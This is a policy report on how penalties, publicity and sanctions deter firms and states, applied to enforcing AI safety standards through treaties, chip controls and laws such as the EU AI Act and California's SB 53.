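A regulator can also deter firms by publicizing its findings. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common rule that its regional offices should issue a press release when the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff to measure how the press releases affected other workplaces.

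A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. If workplaces near the first then behave differently from those near the second, publicity is the likely cause, since the fines are almost the same. OSHA hadn't told employers about the press-release cutoff, so they had no reason to bargain their penalties down to just below it.

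Johnson found that after a press release, workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. One release prevented as many violations as 210 additional inspections, a large effect given that the agency and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. Johnson's 2022 slides show improvements up to 50 kilometres away.

OSHA finds violations only where it inspects, and Johnson acknowledges that this could distort the result. If a press release changed which workplaces OSHA visited, recorded violations might fall without workplaces becoming safer. But inspections prompted by a death or another very serious accident also became less common after a press release, and the location of those inspections depends on where the accidents happen, not on OSHA's choice.

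*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that employers improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson interprets this to mean that employers worried more about their workers than about OSHA, because workers with bargaining power could use news of a violation to demand safer conditions or higher pay. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but rival companies compete to hire them, which may give them similar power. Publicity would then deter a developer only if its staff cared about the violation.

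### New laws and punishment by themselves

Research on corporate crime as a whole is less encouraging. Systematic reviews by Simpson and co-authors (2014) and Schell-Busey and co-authors (2016) covered studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affected offending by companies and their managers. They found little evidence that a new law or punishment deterred much by itself. Combinations of measures, such as inspections along with education and penalties, worked better. The mills partly fit this pattern, since besides facing fines, they reported monthly and were inspected about once a year.

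The results may be weak partly because companies adjust to penalties in ways that reduce their effect. In *Profitable Misconduct*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, even when authorities target the managers personally. For example, a company could offset a manager's risk of a fine with a larger bonus.

They also warn that discounts for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase harm. If misconduct earns a company 10 and the expected penalty is 12, a one-third discount for having a compliance programme lowers the expected penalty to 8 and makes the misconduct profitable. Signatories of the EU's code of practice could reportedly expect smaller fines, which carry the same risk unless signing also makes violations rarer or easier to detect.

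### Persuasion first, with a severe last resort

The best-known proposal for combining measures is *responsive regulation*, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in a 1992 book of that name. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, the regulator tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm complies, the regulator moves back down.

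Ayres and Braithwaite expect persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, to settle most cases because firms know that severe sanctions at the top could follow. Starting with persuasion also avoids antagonizing firms that were willing to comply, as the threatened fine seems to have antagonized willing participants in Fehr and Rockenbach's experiment. A regulator with several sanctions can usually find one it is willing to impose, whereas a regulator that can only warn a firm or close it will often do nothing after the warning.

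In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz reaches a similar conclusion using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies spread when they do well against the others in use. In his model, regulators and firms both benefit from cooperating if the regulator is "at once vengeful and forgiving". Firms must also care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up the short-term gains from evasion.

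Blundell and colleagues provide the strongest quantitative evidence for escalation, but escalation in the EPA's system starts with a formal violation, so their results provide little evidence about persuasion. The paper mill evidence weakens the case for the lower steps of the pyramid, since formal notices had no detectable effect on the mills. This may be because the regulator fined firms for only about one violation in 18, which gave them little reason to fear that a notice would lead to anything worse.

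Shimshack and Ward (2018) question whether a regulator with limited resources should concentrate on the worst offenders. A firm may violate often because complying is very expensive for it, and harsher treatment may then change nothing. The same effort might get several occasional violators to comply.

A common criticism of responsive regulation is that regulators hesitate to use the last step. Closing a firm hurts its workers and customers, and the bigger the firm, the more people will object. Blundell and colleagues note that driving plants out of business over small violations would undermine political support for the EPA and the Clean Air Act. Once firms conclude that the regulator will never use the last step, the most severe sanction they fear is the one below it. Outsiders will struggle to notice the problem, because the last step also goes unused when the threat of it works.

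AI regulators would also have to move up the enforcement pyramid quickly. If each of five steps took two months, a developer could sell a model for ten months before facing the final sanction, and it might have replaced the model by then. For a dangerous release, the regulator may need to skip the lower steps. The EU's powers over AI models also range from requests for information to withdrawal from the market.

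### Security rules in nuclear, chemical and health care

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organization, studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards to learn what might work for AI. Their report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, covers industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

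Case studies concluded that systems for enforcing security requirements need a capable lead organization, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and either penalties or benefits that the organization can withdraw. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common, so a heavy fine can't make up for missing audits. The systems also worked better when the requirements matched each firm's risk and resources, and when firms had a say in designing them. The case studies can't show how much each element contributed.

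Mitch and colleagues used the lessons to compare four ways of securing frontier AI. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards for all high-risk developers | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
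| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation and voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low | Low |

Much of this ranking comes from how easily developers can refuse each scheme. A developer can avoid the federal authorization scheme by giving up government contracts, and it can stay out of an industry scheme by accepting some damage to its reputation. Both schemes would therefore have to keep their requirements mild enough that developers still wanted to join. Only the mandatory standards could be demanding without driving developers away, and Mitch and colleagues would back them with penalties that increase in stages, up to suspending a developer's operations.

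### How AI differs

An AI regulator would deal with far fewer companies. The EPA's records include more than 100,000 plants and Shimshack and Ward's include 217 mills, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. If one were fined, all the others would hear about it, but there would be only a few of them to deter. Each company would also be harder to shut down and might be less easily intimidated. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution from 116 American mills, found that plants belonging to larger firms responded less to inspections than other plants did, but more to other kinds of enforcement.

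A regulator has more leverage over a firm it will deal with again. A paper mill may face the same regulator for decades, but an AI company in a race may think mainly about its next release. In Harrington's model with the numbers above, a firm in the strict group would comply at a cost of up to about 352 if there were a 90% chance of another round. The limit would fall to about 202 if that chance were 50%, and to 150, the expected fine, if there were no further rounds. Developers that release several models a year give a regulator repeated contact. But if one release could bring lasting dominance or cause irreversible harm, stricter treatment of later releases would come too late.

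Violations are also harder to measure in AI. A mill's permit limits its discharge, and an inspector can take a sample. Whether a developer tested a model thoroughly enough is often a matter of judgement, as in the dispute over OpenAI's coding model. The evidence from mills therefore applies best to duties that anyone can check, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident within 15 days. A regulator could make other duties easier to check by specifying which tests a developer must run and who may repeat them.

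The mills and factories broke the rules by exceeding limits or neglecting hazards. Unlike an AI developer that refuses safety standards, they did not openly reject the Clean Water Act or the safety laws, and a mill that depended on a river could not easily have moved to another country. These studies are good evidence about how threats affect cheating and carelessness, but much weaker evidence about how threats affect open refusal or relocation abroad.

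## Sanctions between states and their proposed use in AI agreements

A government can avoid a treaty by not signing it, and no court can make it sign. Other governments can only penalize refusal, usually by cutting off trade, aid or finance. They have done this often enough for researchers to count the results, which are better evidence about open refusal than any of the evidence from the mills.

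### How often threats between states succeed

Drezner tested for the selection effect in 195 cases, beginning in the mid-1970s, in which the United States threatened other countries over trade barriers, workers' rights or the environment. US law sets out a procedure for such disputes, so the threats are on record even when no sanctions followed. Drezner counted a target as yielding only if it kept its promises, so a new law that it never enforced counted as a failure.

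Targets yielded in 67% of the cases that ended without sanctions and in 42% of the cases where the United States imposed them. Of the 115 successes, 90 (78%) came without sanctions, as the selection effect implies.

The two percentages don't show that a threat works better than a sanction, though. Countries that suffered sanctions had normally ignored a threat first, and the 67% leaves those failed threats out. Drezner's figures look different when each case is followed from the threat onwards:

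| Dispute | Threats | Yielded to the threat | Held out, no sanctions | Held out, sanctioned | Yielded after sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 86 | 40 (47%) | 31 | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Workers' rights | 33 | 15 (45%) | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Environment | 76 | 35 (46%) | 3 | 38 | 20 (53%) |
| All | 195 | 90 (46%) | 45 | 60 | 25 (42%) |

Counted this way, threats worked 46% of the time and sanctions 42%, nearly the same rate. Drezner also reports a 92% success rate for environmental threats that ended without sanctions. The figure is high because the United States sanctioned 38 of the 41 countries that held out, which left almost no failed threats in the group. Overall, environmental targets yielded to threats about as often as other targets.

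The United States punished 93% of the countries that refused its environmental demands and only 33% of those that refused its trade demands, yet the same share yielded to the threat in both groups. This fits poorly with the theory of credible threats, although the comparison is rough because the demands and the countries differed. Elizabeth DeSombre, who collected the environmental cases, also noticed that many targets gave in within a few days of the sanctions, once they saw that the threat was serious. Some governments may not believe a threat until sanctions begin.

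### Which demands other countries accept

The kind of demand mattered a good deal. *Determinants and Effectiveness of "Aggressively Unilateral" U.S. Trade Actions* (Elliott and Richardson, 1997) analysed 87 trade disputes, most of which Drezner also used. The United States succeeded in 20 of 27 cases when it complained about a barrier at the border, such as a tariff or quota on goods, but in 25 of 60 when it complained about anything else, such as domestic regulations or the treatment of foreign services. An AI safety standard belongs in the harder group because it asks a government to change how it regulates companies at home.

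Countries that depended on the American market yielded more often. A country whose exports to the United States were larger than average by about 7% of its national income was about 13 percentage points more likely to yield. Explicit public threats, including published lists of goods that the United States would penalize, made no detectable difference. Elliott and Richardson suspect that these threats may only have stiffened resistance.

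Thirty of the 87 disputes ended in an agreement that the target never carried out or later reversed. Counting every signed agreement as a success would raise the success rate from 52% to 86%.

The data also omit practices that governments dropped before any American company complained and complaints that companies never made because they expected to lose. Elliott and Richardson can't tell which omission is more common.

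### The dispute over what counts as success

Economists and political scientists have argued for decades about how often sanctions work, partly because they define success differently. In the best-known early count, Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott found that 34% of sanctions between 1900 and 1990 succeeded. Robert Pape reviewed their 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five, or about 5% of all cases. He thought that military force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never conceded in eight, and that six were not economic sanctions. He found the remaining three impossible to judge.

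Much of that disagreement is about what made the target country give in. If it gives in after both an embargo and an invasion, Pape credits the invasion, while Hufbauer and colleagues allow that the embargo may have contributed. Neither count provides much evidence about threats, since only five of the 116 cases in the original data ended before sanctions began. Four of those five were complete successes.

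Pape would also exclude Drezner's trade disputes, because less is at stake in them than in security disputes. Drezner replies that higher stakes would lower the success rates of both threats and sanctions, so most successes would still come before sanctions were imposed. That seems right, but it means his success rates can't be applied to an AI treaty, which the major powers would treat as a security matter.

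A much larger dataset, called Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, includes both kinds of dispute. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe 1,412 cases, of which 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended with only a threat. The success rate depends heavily on the definition:

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
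|---|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, at least partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gave in or the two sides settled | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| The threatening side did better, in the coders' view | 454 | 32% | 44% |

The second definition is generous, because a negotiated settlement may mean that the target accepted half of a safety standard or that the threatening state dropped most of its demands.

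On that generous definition, 262 of the 576 successes (45%) came at the threat stage. This selection effect is weaker than in Drezner's cases, but still large. On the strict definition, states that acted together succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for states acting alone. Part of that gap may arise because allies are easier to recruit against a weak or unpopular target.

### Whether targets respond as the theory predicts

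*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) used 625 threats from this dataset to test the bargaining theory behind the selection effect. Of the 625 targets, 134 (21%) gave in to the threat. The threatening states then sanctioned 285 of the 491 that held out, and 93 of those (33%) gave in. Threats succeeded more often than sanctions by Drezner's method, which counts only the threats that ended without sanctions (39%), but less often as a share of all threats made (21%).

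Both datasets therefore show that many successes come before sanctions are imposed, but neither shows that a threat is generally more likely to work than a sanction. States sanctioned 57% of the targets that held out in Drezner's cases and 58% in the other dataset, so a government that refused could expect to avoid sanctions about four times in ten.

Morgan and Kobayashi found that targets yielded less readily when the threatening state cared a lot about the issue, although they measured this only roughly, by whether the dispute concerned security. If targets weighed up their opponents as the theory assumes, they would yield more readily in such cases. States were also more inclined to impose sanctions when a target held out against a very costly threat. The model predicts the opposite, because holding out shows that the target is tough. As predicted, targets yielded less often when the sanctions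 would have been expensive for the threatening state, but this result weakened once the researchers allowed for other differences between the cases.

They suggest that the theory is wrong to treat a sanction that cancels $3 million of trade a year as costing $3 million every year until someone gives in. In practice, companies find other suppliers and customers, or close down, so most of the cost comes at the start. A target that has already paid for the adjustment gains little by yielding later. If this is right, sanctions that don't work quickly won't work later.

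Some features of a threat seem to help. In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, threats with a clear demand succeeded considerably more often. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites an earlier analysis of the same dataset, in which threats of severe costs were far more effective than others. A state that wants others to adopt an AI safety standard should therefore say exactly which tests or limits it wants, and threaten a penalty that would hurt within months.

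### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol probably contains the most successful penalty for staying outside an international standard. This 1987 treaty phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members had to stop importing these chemicals from countries outside the treaty. Later rules also banned exports of the chemicals to those countries, and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could ask for an exemption if it met the treaty's limits and reported its data.

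Members of the Montreal Protocol had their own reasons to carry out the threat to ban trade in CFCs with non-members. Without the bans, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to members, who would have paid for substitutes without protecting the ozone layer. Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made the threat credible, and that the bans made refusal unattractive once enough countries had joined. The treaty also could not take effect until countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so any outsider would lose access to most of the market at once.

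Members hardly needed to use the bans, because by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. But countries also had other reasons to join. Rich countries wanted the treaty anyway. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs, even if no other country did, would cost the US about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. In the same year DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid their additional costs.

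China and India are the best evidence of how much the threat achieved by itself. The treaty included the trade limits from 1987, but both countries stayed out until members had agreed on the fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, so a trade ban would have hurt them less than it would a small exporter. The threat may well have been enough to persuade smaller countries, but China and India, the two largest holdouts, also wanted money.

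The treaty has also dealt with cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Measurements from South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. No factory had reported the emissions, and it took years for anyone to detect them in the atmosphere.

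### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members but assesses nearly every country against these standards, including many that had no part in writing them. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative and threatened to have its members restrict business with them. It later called for such restrictions against only three, Nauru, Ukraine and Myanmar. By October 2006 it had taken all 23 off the list.

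Since 2010 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has kept two lists and updated them three times a year. The "grey list" names countries that have promised to fix specific faults by a deadline, and it carries no formal penalty. The "black list" has seldom held more than a few countries. The FATF asks its members to treat dealings with them as high-risk and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures. By early 2024 it had publicly named more than 100 jurisdictions, and more than 80 of them had made the required changes and been removed from the lists.

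Most of the penalty for being on the grey list comes from banks. A bank that handles payments from a listed country has to make more checks and risks trouble with its own regulator, so it may charge more or refuse the business. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that the number of international payments a country received fell by up to 10% after it was listed. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated a much larger effect: capital inflows fell by 7.6% of national income.

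Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than other countries did. She attributes this mainly to pressure from banks and investors. Countries had responded slowly to an earlier duty that carried no penalty, which supports her explanation. The UN Security Council made such laws compulsory in 2001, but many countries still hadn't passed adequate ones when the new lists began nine years later. Governments may also have had other reasons to pass these laws after the attacks of September 2001, and the reviews themselves may have helped by telling countries what to fix.

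Whether the lists reduced money laundering is less clear. The organization's own review in 2022 found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were not using them effectively. Iran and North Korea have stayed on the black list for years, but both were already largely cut off from international finance, so listing them could restrict their access little further.

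Once a country is on the list, the penalty is nearly automatic, because each bank acts to protect itself. Something similar could happen in AI if cloud companies, insurers or chip sellers treated customers from an uncertified country as a legal risk. But the decision to list a country is still political. The organization suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

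### Whether treaties need enforcement

Most states obey most of the treaties they sign, and few treaties have strong penalties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), infer from this that penalties are largely unnecessary. States negotiate treaties that suit them, and their officials then routinely follow the rules. When a state falls short, it is usually because the text was unclear, the state lacked money or skill, or the changes took longer than planned. Chayes and Chayes would deal with such failures through reporting, technical help and discussion. They regard sanctions as expensive, hard to organize and rarely worth the effort.

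Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, which argues that compliance is high because most treaties require little of states. They call an agreement "deep" if it makes states behave very differently from how they would have without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by breaking it, and the larger the penalty has to be.

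Suppose a government would spend 5 units on testing AI models without a treaty. If a treaty requires 5, the government will comply perfectly, but the treaty will achieve nothing. If it requires 6, the prospect of embarrassment may be enough to secure the extra unit. If it requires 20, the government saves 15 by breaking it, and if it thinks purely in these terms, only a penalty worth more than 15 will stop it. Perfect compliance at 5 is no evidence of what would happen at 20. States choose which treaties to make and tend to choose easy ones, so this is another case of the selection effect.

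The Montreal Protocol offers evidence for both sides. It was a deep agreement backed by trade penalties, as Downs and colleagues would expect. But when Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the banned chemicals and arranged funding to close the factories producing them, which happened in 2000. Chayes and Chayes would emphasize the funding. Penalties may not change the behavior of a country that can't afford to comply, but one that is unwilling may take the money and continue as before.

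Whether an AI agreement needs penalties probably depends on the standard. A duty to publish a safety plan is shallow, and unclear text or a shortage of skilled inspectors may explain most breaches of it. A ban on training more capable models would be one of the deepest agreements states have ever made, because it would stop companies from doing what they now spend most of their money on. States' compliance with shallow treaties gives little reason to expect that they would obey such a ban without a penalty.

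### Chips in return for safeguards

Several proposals would use access to advanced AI chips the way the Montreal Protocol uses access to markets. In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing AI, Haydn Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. A new international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

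A country that wants large data centres but can't make the chips would then have to regulate its developers first. The penalty for not doing so is a refusal to sell, which exporting states already know how to carry out through export controls. The United States can also apply such controls to its own companies, as it did in 2026. The refusal comes before any dangerous training, so it only has to deter that training, not compel a country to stop it.

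Export controls can deny a country new chips, but they don't affect the chips it already owns. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose combining export controls with a global register of chips and limits built into the hardware. One such limit is offline licensing, in which a chip needs periodic licence renewals to keep working at full capacity. A country that broke the agreement would lose full use of its existing chips without anyone having to seize them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to withholding income tax from wages, whereas fines and seizures are more like collecting unpaid tax afterwards.

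Licences would also make the threat far more frightening, perhaps too frightening. A government might refuse to build its hospitals or army around chips that a foreign state could switch off, and would then look for other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware mechanisms in particular are not all ready for use.

### Enforcing a ban on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter treaty. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The treaty would stop the development of such AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades.

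The agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the agreement would rule out new models on a scale that many developers have already passed. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could produce dangerous models with less computation.

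The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but let others continue, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore have to bring in all other countries, increasing the pressure in steps. It would start with diplomacy and offers of security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would then deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out, and after that impose economic sanctions and visa bans. If a country still kept trying to develop superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt its work.

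That order resembles the enforcement pyramid of Ayres and Braithwaite, and the last step is again the most doubtful. The steps also work only against countries weaker than the coalition. Washington and Beijing could put enormous pressure on a smaller country, but they have much less leverage over each other. If China broke the agreement, the obvious American response would be to resume training. In the race model of Han and colleagues, that kind of retaliation failed to hold back a developer that had gained a lead by cutting corners first. The agreement relies heavily on inspection partly because a breach gives little advantage if the other side discovers it early.

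Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty. A government must also strongly believe in the danger before it will punish others for ignoring it. The United States thought it would benefit from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, but few governments expect the same from stopping AI.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a threat that needs no treaty. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists. A state could begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb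 the data centre. Because each side knows this, neither should try for a decisive lead. The paper also proposes strict controls to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states.

Sabotage has a clear advantage over sanctions because it can stop a project without first changing a government's mind. It can also work on a country that makes its own chips.

But a threat needs a clear forbidden act, and "a bid for dominance" is hard to define. An AI company improves its models a little every month. As with Schelling's child wading into the water, no single step looks worth a war, and sabotage may be too late by the time the danger is obvious. A state may also fear that its rival will attack an ordinary commercial project by mistake. Restraint would then not keep the state safe, and the threat would lack the promise Schelling thought every threat needs, that a state that complies will be spared.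 Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states explain their escalation steps to one another and allow some inspection, which would bring their proposal closer to a treaty.

### Four ways the threat could fail

A government might build a hidden project. At half its top speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A secret site with 1,600 would need about two weeks. Those chips would cost around $50 million and draw perhaps 2 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres. Grunewald and Fist (2025), at the Center for a New American Security, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A treaty would have to work far better than present export controls. But the largest models of 2025 took hundreds of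 times as much computation as this limit, so a project that tried to match them would be much harder to hide.

Leaders might also be *unwilling to act*. Drezner cites an estimate that sanctions cost the United States $18 billion a year in lost exports in the 1990s. A chip ban hurts some of the world's most valuable companies, which can lobby against it. The follow-through rate of a little under 60% comes mostly from disputes with much less at stake, and many of the targets were weak. The rate could be much lower against a nuclear-armed state.

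A third problem is that *rivals can make their own chips*. China has put great effort into this since the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, and Huawei now sells AI chips made in China. Morgan and Kobayashi's point about adjustment applies especially here. Suppose that going without foreign chips costs a country 10 units a year, and that building its own industry costs 25 once. Enduring a one-year ban is cheaper than building. If the country expects the ban to last more than two and a half years, building is cheaper, and once the factories exist the threat is worthless. The country may even start to build when it first hears the threat, before any ban. A threat to withhold chips therefore weakens each time a government takes it seriously, whereas a regulator can threaten fines repeatedly without this problem.

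A state might join an AI agreement, collect the benefits and then withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Montreal Protocol handles withdrawal better, because a country that leaves automatically faces the trade limits on non-members. An AI agreement could likewise limit trade in new chips with states that leave. For chips supplied before withdrawal, it would need licences that expire, or a requirement that members rent chips at monitored sites and never own them.

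### Which conditions hold for AI

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Financial lists | AI chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few parties control something outsiders need | Yes, the largest markets | Yes, international banking | Yes for most countries, less for China |
| Others can see a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes if it is open, less so for hidden training or research |
| Carrying out the threat costs little | Mostly | Mostly | No, chip sales are very valuable |
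| Major powers gain by complying alone | Yes | Partly | Doubtful during a race |
| There is time to correct cheating | Yes, though slowly | Yes | Perhaps not |

The first condition is the strongest argument for using chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But the suppliers are all in the United States or in places friendly to it. Chips are therefore a good threat for Washington to use, but they would work poorly in an agreement that Washington itself might refuse, because no other country could easily cut off American developers.

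Open refusal will be easy to see, since everyone will know which governments have signed. It will be much harder to judge whether a signatory is enforcing the standard, and the financial lists suggest that many would pass the right laws and then neglect them. Computation can be measured and large data centres are hard to conceal, but research into better methods may leave no trace except on a few computers and in a few people's memories.

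Countries that want AI but can't make the chips, such as the Gulf states that are building large data centres, would lose a real benefit by staying outside an agreement. For them, conditional access looks much like the Montreal Protocol, and a moderate safety standard might spread in the same way, with little need to refuse anyone. China and the United States have large home markets and industries of their own, as China and India did in 1987. Trade limits alone did not bring China and India into the Protocol, and the fund that did was small compared with what either China or the United States now expects to earn from AI.

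A coalition could also face threats from outside. Morgan and colleagues count 71 cases between 2000 and 2005 in which the United States threatened sanctions against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court, to make them promise not to hand over Americans. A great power that rejected an AI standard could similarly threaten countries that adopted it, and a small country would then have to decide whether to believe that threat or the coalition's.

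## How AI penalties compare with the gains from refusing

A developer can look up the maximum penalty under a domestic law, while a government facing sanctions has to guess what they would cost. The laws that matter most to frontier developers are the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

### What each law punishes

| Law | Punishable conduct | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Punishes refusing a safety measure? |
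|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited uses of AI | 7% of yearly worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities | Yes |
| | Breaking duties on high-risk AI systems or on transparency | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities | Yes for high-risk systems |
| | Giving authorities false or incomplete information | 1% or €7.5 million, whichever is higher | Mainly national authorities | No, reporting only |
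| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaking the rules on general-purpose models; refusing information, access for an evaluation or a requested measure | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Not publishing required documents; misleading statements; not reporting incidents; breaking one's own safety plan | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Only measures in the developer's own plan |
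| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Attorney general | Only measures in the developer's own plan |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, and not having an independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Attorney general | Measures in the developer's own plan, and the audit |

The EU figures are from the European Commission's *Article 101* and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduce the Act as amended in July 2026. The state figures are from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

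New York and Illinois follow SB 53 in holding a large developer to a safety plan that it writes itself. A developer that skips a safety test therefore breaks the law only if it promised the test in its plan.

The EU's rules go further because the Commission can fine developers for refusing measures they never promised to take. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026. But a recent amendment delayed many of the duties on high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

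Lawmakers in California and New York cut the maximum penalties by 90% before their laws took effect. The maximum in California's SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million during its passage, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's original version allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and let the attorney general ask a court to order compliance (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1422*, 2026). The amended penalty clause takes effect on 1 January 2027 and no longer mentions court orders (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026).

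The main state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Under SB 53, a well-funded laboratory with few customers must still report serious incidents, but it faces no civil penalty if it doesn't. SB 53 also doesn't define what counts as a single violation. A developer that went a year without a safety plan could pay at most $1 million if a court treated this as one violation, but up to $365 million if the court counted each day as a new one.

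### What a month's delay is worth

Becker's condition compares these penalties with the gain from refusing, which depends heavily on revenue. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single unnamed source, so neither figure is confirmed. OpenAI's chief financial officer has confirmed revenue of more than $20 billion for 2025. All three figures are annualized, meaning they project a recent period's revenue over a whole year.

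If a safety test delays a developer's newest model, the developer loses only part of its revenue for that period, because most customers will go on paying for the older models. For a developer that earns $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month, a month's delay to a model that would add 10% to revenue costs $500 million, and a week's delay costs about $125 million. The 10% is a guess, and the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue because the developer has to pay for the computing needed to serve customers.

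The table shows the expected cost of four penalties, in millions of dollars.

| Penalty | Full size | 90% likely | 30% likely | 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fine for a first violation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3% of turnover of $20 billion | 600 | 540 | 180 | 60 |
| 3% of turnover of $60 billion | 1,800 | 1,620 | 540 | 180 |
| A month without the newest model | 500 | 450 | 150 | 50 |

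The state fine can't deter a developer from skipping either test, even if it is certain to be imposed. If the chance of a penalty is 10%, only the largest fine deters skipping the week-long test, and no penalty deters skipping the month-long one. At 30%, the two turnover fines and the suspension all deter skipping the shorter test, but only the largest fine deters skipping the longer one. At 90%, both turnover fines deter skipping either test.

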